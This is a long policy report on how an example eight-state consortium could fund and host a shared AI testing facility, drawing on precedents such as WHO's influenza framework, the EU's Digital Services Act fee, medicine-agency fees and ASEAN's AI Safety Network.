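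| AI development bonds | investors lend now, and donors' pledges repay them | suits a building or a computer, not yearly tests |
| Debt swaps | a creditor cancels debt and the debtor spends the money on AI | could pay for a poorer member's own institute |
| Co-financing | development banks lend alongside the fund | weak, because published tests earn nothing to repay a loan |

The report also suggests a platform where funders would coordinate their plans, and a service that would match in-kind gifts with countries that need them.

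The platforms would donate such a small percentage of each transaction that raising much money would take an enormous volume. At 0.05%, raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions, and at 0.01% it would take $10 trillion. Raising the consortium's $20 million would take between $40 billion and $200 billion. Guterres points to Unitaid, a global health body that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. But governments can require airlines to collect a charge, whereas the platforms' contributions would be voluntary.

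The model for the bonds is Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. Donor countries make legally binding pledges that run for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds against the pledges, Gavi spends the proceeds at once, and the donors' later payments repay the investors. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. If donors pledged the consortium $2 million a year for ten years, bonds at 4% interest would raise about $16.2 million immediately, and the remaining $3.8 million would go to interest. That cost could be justified for a secure building but not for salaries, because the facility would have spent ten years of gifts and would still need to pay its staff in the eleventh year.

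The General Assembly has done little with the options, as far as the public record shows. The United Nations' online tracker for the original request, *Objective 5.9*, lists one milestone, the submission of the report, and marks it completed. By December 2026 there was no public sign that the Global Fund for AI had a trustee, a board or any money. A designer should therefore leave the fund out of the consortium's budget. Even if it opened, it would be better suited to training people in F, G and H than to running the shared facility, because it would be short-lived and focused on the least equipped countries.

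### A private offer to pay for inspections

In October 2026 philanthropists made a more specific offer. The Survival and Flourishing Corp, which organises grants with the fund of the same name, is offering non-governmental bodies $5 million to $20 million to inspect leading AI laboratories, according to *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026), a Chinese trade-news story. The inspectors would look for dangers that arise before a model is released, such as theft from the laboratory or data escaping from a sandbox.

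An independent auditor from outside government starts, supervises and answers for each inspection. A rival laboratory works as the auditor's contractor, supplying extra experts, computing and AI. The inspected laboratory agrees to take part to improve its security and earn trust. This arrangement gives the auditor skills and equipment it could not otherwise afford, but rivals who expect to inspect each other in turn may both inspect leniently. Much depends on whether the auditor can notice this leniency and has the authority to object.

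Tallinn will give at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more in a one-to-two match with other funders. If that means $1 from Tallinn for every $2 from others, $10 million from others would bring the total to the full $20 million, half of it from Tallinn. If nobody else joined, all of the money would come from Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also uses matching pledges in its ordinary grants, partly to make recipients less dependent on one source.

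An intergovernmental facility could not be the supervising auditor, because that role is for non-governmental bodies. The fund can recommend ordinary grants to charities in any country except those "considered adversarial to the US", and to companies only in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, though stricter terms may allow grants to some companies elsewhere. If such a rule excluded the consortium's host, one member's foreign policy could make the whole facility ineligible. The members should check donors' eligibility rules before they choose a host.

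### Rules to write into the fund

Daugirdas suggests three kinds of rule for gifts from governments: a minimum number of donors for each project, a cap on the share any one donor may pay, and a list of conditions the organisation will refuse. Daugirdas offers these as options and thinks detailed amendments are premature until organisations disclose how they handle gifts now. Curl recommends the same rules for an AI organisation, except that the list would be of restrictions the organisation will accept.

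Curl's version of the list is safer because it names the conditions donors may set. A list of forbidden conditions lets through any that its drafters failed to foresee. WHO's lawyers have had to screen out conditions that bar help to countries under the donor's sanctions, and some donors have wanted WHO to hire their nationals. The consortium could let a donor choose a broad danger to test for, such as fraud or cyberattacks, and a language to test in, but not the model, the testers, the scoring or the publication date.

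A rule requiring a minimum number of donors is easy to evade without a cap on each donor's share. Three donors could fund a $1 million project with $980,000, $10,000 and $10,000, and the first would still control it. If no donor may pay more than 40%, the project needs at least three, and the largest two have to reach agreement with another donor or replace at least 20% of the money. A ministry and a state-owned bank from the same country should count as one donor, as should a billionaire and their foundation.

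Curl adds the broader principle that the organisation must be able to perform its core functions even if every voluntary contribution disappears. Gifts would pay for extras such as one-off reports. The consortium's members could cap total gifts at 10% of the $20 million budget, or $2 million a year. Gifts in kind, including free model credits from AI companies, would count toward the cap at their market price.

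The $2 million a year in gifts must come on top of the $20 million in dues. The facility would then have $22 million while the gifts last and its full planned budget when they stop. If the gifts instead reduced dues to $18 million, A, B and C would each save $500,000 under the 25% ceiling, so all three would be tempted to accept. But if the donors then left, the facility would have to find $2 million quickly or cut about 11 of its 50 posts. Applying the 40% rule to total gifts as well as to each project would limit any one donor to $800,000 a year, less than State E pays in dues.

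These limits can be expensive. Suppose a foundation offers $5 million a year to test AI agents. The facility could accept at most $800,000 and would have to refuse the other $4.2 million. If each dollar of testing produces between $1.80 and $3 of benefit, as in the earlier examples, the refusal costs between $7.6 million and $12.6 million of benefit a year, unless the foundation pays somebody else to do the work. The facility could accept a single $5 million gift if the donor spread it over seven years. In an emergency, the board could vote publicly to lift the cap for one year, with no automatic renewal. Daugirdas warns that exceptions tend to become routine, because officials do not like to annoy donors and because other organisations compete for the same money.

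Publishing the terms of each gift would make the rules harder to bend. WHO and the UN's human rights office publish their donors' names and the amounts given, but not the conditions each donor set. The consortium could publish every gift agreement in full, along with any waiver and the name of the official who approved it. Daugirdas doubts that telling only the member governments would be enough, because some of them will be donors. Even full publication would not reveal unwritten understandings, so staff need a way to report them without going through the managers who raise the money.

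## Charging AI developers

Under the consortium's rules for gifts, a developer could give the facility at most $800,000 a year and could stop at any time. An industry levy is compulsory, so developers could not withdraw the money or attach conditions to it. Companies that earn revenue from advanced AI would also pay part of the cost, so it would not fall only on states that built none of the technology.

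An international body cannot tax anyone, so either its member states have to pass laws that charge developers, or the developers have to sign contracts agreeing to pay. Either way, the designers of the charge must decide who pays, what the charge is based on, who collects it, and how the money reaches a facility in another country.

### Who pays, and on what base

Charging every company that adapts an AI model could easily cost more than it raised, so proposals usually set a threshold. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill by Jay Obernolte, defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, over the previous three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The bill counts affiliated companies together, so a developer cannot avoid being covered by moving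 its model into a small subsidiary. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses the same computing threshold but a spending threshold of only $100 million in the past year.

Thresholds based on money miss some developers whose models need testing. A laboratory that lets anyone download a powerful model may earn very little, but criminals can run the model in any country. The facility should test it anyway. The levy would then pay to test models whose makers contribute nothing, and the paying developers would probably complain.

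The base determines how the payers split the bill.

| Base | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | follows ability to pay, and companies already keep accounts | a company that builds AI into other products can choose how much to call AI revenue |
| Computing used in training | roughly follows how capable a model is | companies keep the figures secret, and better algorithms need less computing |
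| Models tested | follows the facility's costs | a developer saves money by submitting fewer models |
| Number of users | outsiders can estimate it | a free user counts as much as a paying one |
| Capital spending | grows as the industry builds | a developer that rents its computers has little |

Revenue is the best of these bases for a levy when testing is voluntary. A charge per model would punish the developers that cooperate, and testers depend on their cooperation. Lawmakers have ways to limit the accounting problem. For example, a US House proposal would tax either the value of tokens (the small units of text that models process) or the revenue from AI services and certain deals between affiliated companies, whichever raises more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

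Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Their estimate of $10 million to $50 million is for one company, since it is based on each company spending $19 billion to $100 billion. Five companies would therefore pay $50 million to $250 million in total.

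A formula can also combine a company's size with the work it creates. International Accord's *2026 Pakistan Accord Annual Signatory Fees* (2025) sets the fees for clothing brands that have signed a factory safety agreement. A brand's fee depends on the value of the goods it buys in Pakistan and on the number of factories it uses, since more factories roughly means more inspections. A brand that buys $50 million of goods from ten factories pays $71,500, or 0.14% of its purchases, while one that buys $300 million from 20 factories pays $181,500, or 0.06%.

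Bands like these are easy to administer, but they charge smaller brands a higher rate and make fees jump suddenly. If the first brand's purchases grow past $100 million, its fee rises to $137,500. A flat percentage avoids both problems.

### Collecting the money and sending it abroad

Suppose the consortium wants to raise $5 million a year and each state charges the developers that sell within its borders. If AI sales are proportional to GDP, A collects $2.5 million, B $1 million and H $12,500. H's share would not cover the salary of the official who collects it. One authority, such as A's tax office, would collect more cheaply for all eight states under a joint agreement.

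The agreement also has to settle who owns the levy. If it passes through A's treasury as ordinary revenue, A could count it towards its own dues or hold it back during a dispute. The European Union avoids this by treating its fee on online platforms as assigned revenue, which its budget rules reserve for the purpose named in the law. The consortium's members could promise to transfer the levy within, say, 30 days of collecting it, and to list it separately from dues in the facility's accounts.

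Some parliament will pass its levy law late or refuse to pass one. A state without a levy law could pay its share ($1 million for B) from its general budget. This would give its ministers a reason to get the law passed, and the other members would not have to cover the gap.

Contracts need no legislation, and the developers can pay the facility directly. The difficulty is giving them a reason to sign.

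### Influenza vaccine makers

WHO runs a network of laboratories that tracks influenza and shares virus samples, which manufacturers use to make vaccines and tests. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's members adopted unanimously in 2011, companies that use the network now pay a total of $28 million a year, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. The money helps countries prepare for a pandemic and pays for the response when one comes, as well as for the Framework's secretariat. The members originally set the sum at half the network's running costs, which were about $56 million in 2010.

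To find out who should pay, WHO sends a questionnaire every year to existing contributors, all companies and institutions doing influenza research and development, and every recipient of the virus samples listed in a tracking database. It bases each company's amount on its "nature and capacities". A panel of independent experts reviews the projects that the money will support, and the companies do not choose them.

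In January 2013 WHO's Margaret Chan said that the manufacturers wanted to start paying at once and work out the payment formula later, and that she had been advised to accept, according to IP-Watch's *WHO Plan For Pandemic Flu Proceeds With Questions* (2013). The manufacturers had drafted a formula based on their sales from the previous pandemic, seasonal sales and pre-pandemic sales. Campaign groups asked to see it, but WHO had not published it when IP-Watch's *At WHO, Pharma Suggests Payment Plan For Influenza Virus Use* (2012) appeared. Starting payments early brought in money sooner, but it also meant that the manufacturers wrote the first draft of the formula for their own payments in private.

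A fixed sum in dollars also loses value. The total is still $28 million, but American inflation since 2010 has cut its purchasing power by about a third. A testing facility could index both the total and its dues to inflation.

The Framework gets its strength from controlling access to virus samples. A company outside the network that wants samples has to sign what WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* describes as a legally binding advance supply contract with WHO. A shared AI testing facility lacks this leverage because it needs access to the developers' models, and developers can sell those models without dealing with it.

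The facility would therefore have to offer developers something they want. It could give them one test that eight governments accept in place of eight separate ones, or private results from test sets in languages they have neglected. The member governments could also press developers to sign by buying AI for ministries and hospitals only from those that have. They might not buy enough to sway a leading company, but this could work on companies trying to win government business.

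### The EU's fee on online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for their own supervision. The European Commission, the EU's executive, works out the fee in four steps.

1. It estimates what supervision will cost in the following year.
2. It divides the total among the listed services in proportion to their average monthly users in the EU, and charges less for a service that was on the list for only part of the year.
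3. It caps each company's bill at 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income in the previous year.
4. It spreads the amount that the caps remove over the companies that have not reached theirs.

The Commission collects the money before it spends it. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the companies owed €54.8 million for 2026 costs, and all paid by the deadline of 31 December 2025. The Commission had charged them for €58.2 million of spending in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because many of the 80 people it recruited started later than planned. The surplus of €15.7 million will reduce its cost estimate for 2027. A new testing facility would probably also overestimate how fast it could hire, and carrying a surplus forward would avoid an argument about refunds.

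TikTok and Meta sued over their first bills, for 2023, and won in September 2025. The dispute was mostly about how to count users. The companies counted in different ways and some claimed confidentiality, so the Commission used figures from two data firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and attached its method to each company's bill.

In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted a common method and the use of outside data, because each service's share depends on its size relative to the others. But the law required the Commission to adopt the method in a delegated act, a form of regulation on which national experts give their views and which the European Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission instead put the method in an annex to each bill, which avoided that scrutiny.

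The court annulled the bills but found no error in the duty to pay, so it temporarily left their effects in place. The Commission has up to 12 months after the judgments become final to adopt a proper method and issue new bills, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025). That period has probably not started, because the Commission appealed, as MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reported in January, and both appeals were still pending at the end of March. By December 2026 there was no public sign of a new method.

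By March 2026 the number of cases had grown to eleven, six of them about the 2025 bills. Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok, the German clothing retailer Zalando and the adult site Stripchat had each filed one. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that the companies object to how the Commission counts users and to its use of the whole group's profits. They have still paid while suing. A consortium could copy this by requiring payment first and refunding any company that wins. It should also put the whole formula, including the data source, in the agreement that the parliaments ratify.

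The cap of 0.05% of net income would be a mistake for AI because companies that lose money would owe nothing. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list as a very large search engine in August 2026. If ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, reports a loss for one year, it will owe nothing for the next, and the profitable companies will pay to supervise ChatGPT. AI developers can have large revenue and still lose money because they spend so much on computing, so a cap based on revenue would suit them better.

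### Medicine fees

A testing body can get most of its funding from fees. Drug companies supply about nine-tenths of the European Medicines Agency's budget. A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU pays several hundred thousand euros for the assessment, then yearly fees once the medicine is on sale. Experts from national regulators do most of the assessing, and the agency gives those regulators part of the fee. Small companies and makers of medicines for rare diseases pay less. EU governments contribute the rest of the budget, for work that companies would not pay for.

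Several features protect the agency's judgement. EU law fixes the fees, and a company pays the same whether the agency recommends its medicine or rejects it. The agency's scientific committee appoints the assessors, so the applicant cannot choose a friendly one. Critics still worry that, because the agency gets most of its money from drug companies, it will come to see them as customers and has reason to prefer a steady flow of applications.

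The fees also depend on the rule that a company cannot sell a medicine without authorisation, which leads it to pay and hand over its data. A shared AI facility could not stop a model from going on sale, so fees for each test would bring in only what developers are willing to pay. The agency's rules on fixed fees and on appointing assessors would still be worth copying.

### What developers pay today

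Developers currently pay for outside testing mostly by choice. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a group of philanthropists started the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. This one-off sum was to cover several years of grants, and it is half of what the consortium would spend in a year. Developers also pay some testers directly. Koivula and Tlaie describe these testers as mostly small organisations that can come to depend on the companies whose products they assess, and they find philanthropic money too unpredictable to replace that income.

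Developers have been much more generous with credits for using their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits. The full amount would be about $268 million at October's exchange rate, more than a $5 million annual levy would raise in 50 years.

The comparison makes the credits look more generous than they are, because they cost a company less than their face value and can't be used to pay salaries or buy access to a rival's model. But the size of the gift makes it hard for developers to argue that they can't afford a levy.

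### Bills that would make developers pay

The FRONTIER Act would make developers pay for outside examination in three ways. Large developers would pay the US government a registration fee that covers only the cost of running the register. They would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety rules. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier, who would judge whether their safety rules are good enough and report at least every six months.

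Only the registration fee resembles a levy, and it would not pay for any testing. The developer would choose and directly pay both the auditor and the verifier. To limit this conflict of interest, the bill forbids a developer to tie the auditor's pay to the results, or to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The verifier would also have to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. But a verifier that wants its contract renewed would still have a reason to be lenient. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while it audited Enron's accounts and earned millions from consulting for the company.

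ARI's plan does more to separate the payer from the tester. Developers would pay examination fees into a fund run by the regulator, and the fund would pay the verifiers. The plan would limit the share of a verifier's income that could come from any one developer and would make verifiers rotate. Government examiners would do all the work at first. If enough good verifiers emerged, each developer would eventually choose one verifier for each type of danger, and the government would assign another. If the two findings differed markedly, there would be a review. This is a clever check, since a lenient verifier could be exposed by a stricter one, but it doubles the cost of each examination.

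The US House tax proposal that Osmonbekov describes would raise much more, with rates starting at 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, but the money would go to creating jobs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested taxing revenue from model use at 3% and redistributing the proceeds "in some way". A 3% tax on $200 billion of revenue would raise $6 billion. A government could give testing $5 million a year by setting aside one-twelfth of 1% of that.

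### Would audit fees raise enough?

Curl suggests that an AI organisation could charge for audits if its members made them compulsory. About 45 companies have the resources to build their own foundation models, general-purpose models that others can adapt. Charging each company $200,000 a year would raise $9 million annually, which Curl rounds up to $10 million.

The fee and the number of payers in this estimate are both doubtful. The fee comes from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, which put the cost of an AI audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the example consortium, $200,000 would pay for one tester at the average salary, with $20,000 left for computing. The number of payers depends on where lawmakers set the threshold, and ARI wants to cover only "a handful" of developers.

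| Companies that pay | Fee for each | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | $200,000 | $9 million |
| 10 | $200,000 | $2 million |
| 5 | $200,000 | $1 million |
| 10 | $2 million | $20 million |

The last row shows what ten companies would pay to cover the consortium's whole budget. A $2 million fee would not be extreme, since Curl reports that publicly traded American companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a financial reporting law. But a company would pay that much only to sell in a large market. If eight states with less than 2% of the world economy charged it, some developers might leave. A flat fee would also be hardest on the smallest of the ten companies.

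Curl expects fees to supplement dues. The International Telecommunication Union, for example, gets 20.9% of its budget from activities such as selling publications and charging for radio filings. The consortium's levy would make up a similar share of its budget.

### The consortium's levy

In this invented example, the covered developers have a combined worldwide revenue of $200 billion. A levy of 0.0025% of that revenue raises $5 million. A company with $50 billion in revenue pays $1.25 million, and one with $1 billion pays $25,000.

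Charging worldwide revenue would be hard to defend, because the eight states would be taxing sales made elsewhere. They could instead charge only sales within their borders. Their combined GDP is roughly one-sixtieth of the world's, so if AI sales are proportional to GDP, the developers sell about $3.3 billion there, and a rate of 0.15% would raise the same $5 million. The company with $50 billion in worldwide revenue would sell about $830 million in the eight states and still pay $1.25 million, far too little to make it abandon the market.

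The members also have to choose between a fixed rate and a fixed total. If the industry's revenue doubled, a fixed rate would raise the levy from $5 million to $10 million, while a fixed total of $5 million would halve the rate. Koivula and Tlaie favour a fixed rate because the money would keep pace with development. But a fixed rate would give the facility a financial interest in developers' sales. If a damning test result cost the largest company a tenth of its revenue, the facility would lose $125,000 a year under a fixed rate. Under a fixed total, it would lose nothing, and the other developers would pay slightly more.

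With a fixed total, as the EU discovered, the remaining payers have to cover the share of any company that drops out, and they go to court over it. If the company with $50 billion won an exemption, the others would each pay a third more. A levy on revenue with no profit cap would lead to fewer exemptions than the EU's fee, so a fixed total is still the better choice for the consortium. The members could raise it each year by the same index as their dues.

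Members could use the levy to replace part of their dues or to add to the facility's budget. If it replaced dues, every member would pay a quarter less, and A, B and C would each save $1.25 million under the 25% ceiling. If it added to the budget, the facility would have $25 million, enough to cover a doubling of the computing bill. As with gifts, adding to the budget is safer, at least for the first few years, while courts and foreign governments might still stop the levy. The facility could spend the levy on computing, which it can cut quickly, and keep the dues for salaries. Like the European Commission, it could collect the levy a year in advance, so that a lost court case would not interrupt tests already under way.

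### Objections and replies

The objection that most damages trust is capture, because readers of a report might suspect that testers are lenient with the companies that pay them. The defence is to separate the money from the decisions. The law would set the formula, A's tax office would collect the money, and the facility would choose the models and the testers. No developer could reduce its bill by pleasing the facility or increase the facility's income by paying more. The developer that pays the most would supply $1.25 million of the $25 million budget, or 5%, while A, B and C would each supply 20%.

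All the developers together would still supply 20%, and they share an interest in lenient tests. Koivula and Tlaie also warn of testers who own shares in AI companies or later take jobs there. No payment formula can prevent this, so the facility would need rules on shareholdings and a waiting period before staff could move to a company they had tested. Developers would also lobby over the formula whenever it came up for revision, as the vaccine makers did when WHO was drafting theirs. Publishing every company's submission would at least let others respond to it.

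Developers may pass the cost on to users, but a company that added the full 0.15% to a $20 monthly subscription would charge the subscriber only three cents more a month. Paperwork is a heavier burden for a small developer. One that owes $25,000 could spend as much on accountants, which is a good reason to set the threshold well above $1 billion in revenue.

Some developers will try to avoid the levy. A company could sell AI as part of a larger software package and report that the AI was worth little, or book its sales through a subsidiary outside the consortium. The law can charge sales by the customer's location, treat affiliated companies as one, and let the tax office use an outside estimate when a company's own figures are missing or implausible. The court's acceptance of outside data in the TikTok case is encouraging, although website visits are easier to estimate than a private company's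 revenue. The largest payer would have $1.25 million at stake, so elaborate avoidance would save it little or nothing after legal fees.

The hardest objection comes from the developers' home governments. The US government may see a levy that falls mostly on American companies as a trade barrier. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada, whose economy is larger than those of the eight states combined, dropped the tax the day before the first payments were due. The US government can also interrupt foreign testers' access to new models, as it did to Britain's institute in September 2026. The consortium could lose that access over a $5 million dispute, though it values the access more than the money.

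The consortium could make the levy harder to attack by charging every developer above the threshold, wherever it is based. Peers points out that nearly half of the companies on the EU's list are not American. The members could also replace the levy with a clause in their purchasing contracts that requires any company selling AI to their governments to pay a small percentage for testing. A developer's home government would find it harder to call that a tax, though it might still complain. If the pressure became too great, the members could suspend the charge. The facility would lose the extra computing, but the members' dues would still pay for the planned $20 million programme.

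## Choosing a host and writing the host agreement

A testing facility has to be in some state's territory. That state, the host, controls the border, police, courts and electricity supply around the facility, and no voting rule among the members can take this control away. The members can only ask the host to promise how it will use its control. The host makes these promises in a host agreement, which is normally a treaty.

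### What a host gives and gets

A host usually provides the land or a building, connections to power and data networks, guards and some of the staff. Jordan, for example, gave the land and the building for SESAME, a laboratory that scientists from across the Middle East share. Many hosts also pay a larger share of the cash costs than they would if shares depended only on income.

In return, the host gets jobs and trained people who may later work in its ministries. It also gets influence, which is harder to measure. Its officials can visit the director in an afternoon, while officials from a distant member might visit twice a year. Its researchers can take test slots that others cancel at short notice, which gives them some priority even if the rules don't.

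Suppose that State D in the example consortium offers a secure building that would otherwise cost the facility $2 million a year. The members then have $18 million to divide, and under the 25% ceiling A, B and C pay $4.5 million each instead of $5 million. D pays $3 million in dues, so its total contribution, including the building, is $5 million, compared with $3.33 million if another state hosted.

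Hosting therefore costs D an extra $1.67 million a year. If the 50 staff spend 60% of their $9 million in salaries in D, and sales tax adds a fifth to prices, D's treasury gets back about $900,000. International staff often pay no income tax to the host. The other $770,000 or so buys D skills and influence. D was one of the three states most likely to refuse to join, and hosting gives it a private reason to accept.

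State A is a less attractive host, even though it could easily afford the building. It has the largest economy and can already threaten to withhold its dues, and hosting would also give it control of the premises.

### The clauses that matter

**Legal immunity.** Suppose the facility reports that a popular agent completes half of the phishing tasks it is given, and the agent's maker sues for damages in D's courts. Without immunity, a local judge could order the testers to hand over their secret test tasks. International bodies usually get functional immunity, which covers official work but not, for example, a car crash caused by a tester. The director can waive it. If staff cannot sue their employer in local courts, they also need an independent tribunal to hear their claims.

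The scope of immunity depends on the host's law as well as on the treaty. People in India sued the World Bank's private lending arm over a power plant it had financed. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that a US statute gives international organisations only the limited immunity that foreign governments have. The consortium should define the immunity in the agreement, and D's parliament should write it into national law before the facility opens.

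**Visas for all members' staff.** The United States promised in its 1947 agreement with the United Nations not to obstruct people travelling to the UN on official business, but Congress attached a security reservation. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved a session to Geneva to hear him. In 2025 the United States refused visas to President Mahmoud Abbas and other Palestinian officials, so Abbas addressed the Assembly by video.

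Testers have to enter the isolated computer room in person, so the host agreement should include a clause on visas. D could agree to decide every application within 15 working days, to treat any it has not decided by then as approved, and to give written reasons for a refusal. If D refused more than a set number of one member's staff in a year, the board could move part of the work to another state at D's expense. The clause should also cover staff members' families and visiting engineers from the developers.

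The host can grant export licences only under its own law. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it to that person's country, even if nothing crosses a border. A tester from G could therefore need American permission to work on equipment in D. Even if D had promised access, it could not have exempted testers from the US order that kept Anthropic's latest models from foreign nationals earlier in 2026. Before choosing a site, the members should list every export licence the facility needs, who issues it and which nationalities it covers.

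**Data and model security.** The host's intelligence services are well placed to break in because the building and its cables are on their territory. China paid for and built the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the building's computers had been sending data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and African Union officials denied it. Whether or not the report was true, a donated building comes with wiring that someone else installed. The consortium could accept D's building but buy its own network equipment, let inspectors from other members examine it, and require D to report any breach within a day.

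**Equal access.** The agreement should state in advance how much testing time the host gets for its contribution, and the facility should publish a log of who used the machines. A host that wants first use can then bargain for it openly. The clause must also cover emergencies, when D's government may want the whole facility to examine one dangerous model. The board could grant such a request for a fixed number of days, on the same terms for every member.

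**Equipment on closure.** Buildings normally go back to the host, as NATO's depots did, but computers and test sets need separate rules. If $5 million of equipment loses a third of its value each year, it is worth about $1 million after four years, so a dispute over it in the fifth year would hardly justify the legal fees. The members could let the host buy the equipment at an independent valuation and share the proceeds in proportion to what each paid. The facility should destroy its copies of confidential models before it hands over the building, with witnesses from at least two members other than the host.

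The host may also leave the organisation. When Britain left the European Union, the European Medicines Agency had to move from London to Amsterdam in 2019. Its lease on its London offices ran until 2039, with around £500 million of rent still to pay, and the High Court refused to release it from the lease. The host agreement could require a departing host to keep the premises open for two years and take over any lease.

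### Southeast Asia's safety network

The AI Safety Network of ASEAN, a bloc of eleven Southeast Asian states, is the closest thing to a shared AI safety body with a promised host. Malaysia proposed the network and has offered to host it, but so far there have mostly been announcements.

After ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the AI Safety Network in January 2025, Malaysia's digital ministry led a feasibility study and consultations. ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration founding the network that October. The network is voluntary and non-binding, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a summary from a civil-society project. The leaders left the funding model to their digital ministers and asked Malaysia to bring them a formal proposal.

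Two days later, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, promised a regional headquarters in Kuala Lumpur early in 2026 (Engku Shariful Azni, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Regional HQ To Be Established In Kuala Lumpur*, 2025). A statement from MyDIGITAL, an agency of his ministry, described a permanent secretariat hosted by Malaysia only as "envisioned" (*Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*, 2025). A governing council of senior officials would set the network's direction, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025).

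After the digital ministers met in Hanoi in January 2026, Gobind announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). The ministers' own text, ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), lists the network among the "supporting mechanisms" of the bloc's working group on AI governance, but names no host, staff or budget. The public commitment to a site therefore comes mainly from Malaysia, which wants to host.

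The network then became less of a priority. In their statement from the May meeting in the Philippines, the leaders welcomed a shared computing facility and a proposed AI hub for small businesses, but did not mention the safety network in the passages on digital policy and AI (ASEAN, 2026). In July ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2026), said in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* that the network "will be formally established within this year". By early December there was no public sign of an open secretariat, a director, staff or a budget.

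It is also unclear who would pay. Under ASEAN's Charter, members share the running costs of the main secretariat in Jakarta equally, so Laos pays as much as Singapore. Under the same rule, each of the network's eleven members would pay about $136,000 a year for a hypothetical ten-person secretariat with an annual budget of $1.5 million. Malaysia could pay the whole sum itself, so money alone does not explain the delay, although nobody wants to be the first to propose a figure in writing.

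Outside partners may pay for some of it. In Hanoi the ministers encouraged partner countries and international organisations to help with financing. At the November summit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security, according to *ASEAN* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam. If Japan's money arrived before the members' dues, Japan's priorities could shape the network before the members had agreed on their own.

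No public source suggests that the network tests AI systems. Bernama describes it as a platform for training, preparing regulators and developing safeguards. ASEAN and Japan's *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers’ Joint Statement* (2026) divides the work most clearly. It puts testing, benchmarks and evaluation methods under the working group and a separate testing programme, while the network's partnership programme "focuses on capacity building". So even a fully staffed secretariat in Kuala Lumpur would at first coordinate work done by others.

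*ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a page from Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, shows that the group's meetings and events have been concentrated in Singapore. Singapore also has the region's only institute in the international Network. Southeast Asia may end up with its secretariat in one country and most of its testing skill in another. That could work, since officials in Kuala Lumpur can organise training that Singaporean testers deliver. But a secretariat without testers cannot judge the work it coordinates, so it should at least borrow a few.

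### What two shared machines cost their hosts

The European Spallation Source (ESS) in Lund, Sweden, will use beams of neutrons to study materials. Its 13 member countries agreed on a construction budget of about €1.84 billion in 2013 prices. Sweden took on 35% (about €645 million) and Denmark 12.5% (€230 million), so the two hosts together carried almost half of the cost. Denmark's share makes sense because it hosts the data and software centre in Copenhagen and so gets some of the jobs.

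Other ESS members supply much of their share in kind, as components built by their own laboratories and companies. ESS credits each component at a value the members agreed in advance, and the supplier bears any cost above that value. The consortium should apply the same rule to D's building and credit D with $2 million a year even if construction runs over budget.

A host's percentage share matters most when the project exceeds its budget. The European Spallation Source (ESS) planned its first neutrons for 2019, but in 2021 its members approved a new schedule, at extra cost, with regular experiments for outside scientists starting in 2027. At a 35% share, Sweden would pay €35 million of a €100 million overrun. A host agreement should state whether the host's share applies to overruns or only to the original budget, because a treasury that approved a fixed sum may not expect to pay more.

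The arrangement suits AI testing less well than a neutron source, because a testing facility is cheap to build and expensive to run. If fitting out D's building cost $8 million and D paid 47.5%, it would pay $3.8 million once. The facility would spend $200 million over its first ten years, mostly on salaries and computing. D could look generous at first and then pay no more than any other member toward the running costs. The members should therefore compare bids by what each host would pay over ten years.

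EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating states, ties use more closely to payment. It buys supercomputers and places them with national centres that compete to host them. The EU pays up to half the purchase price of the largest machines and up to 35% for mid-sized ones. In return, it gets computing time in proportion to its contribution. EuroHPC allocates that time to researchers across Europe after expert review, and the host and its partners use the rest.

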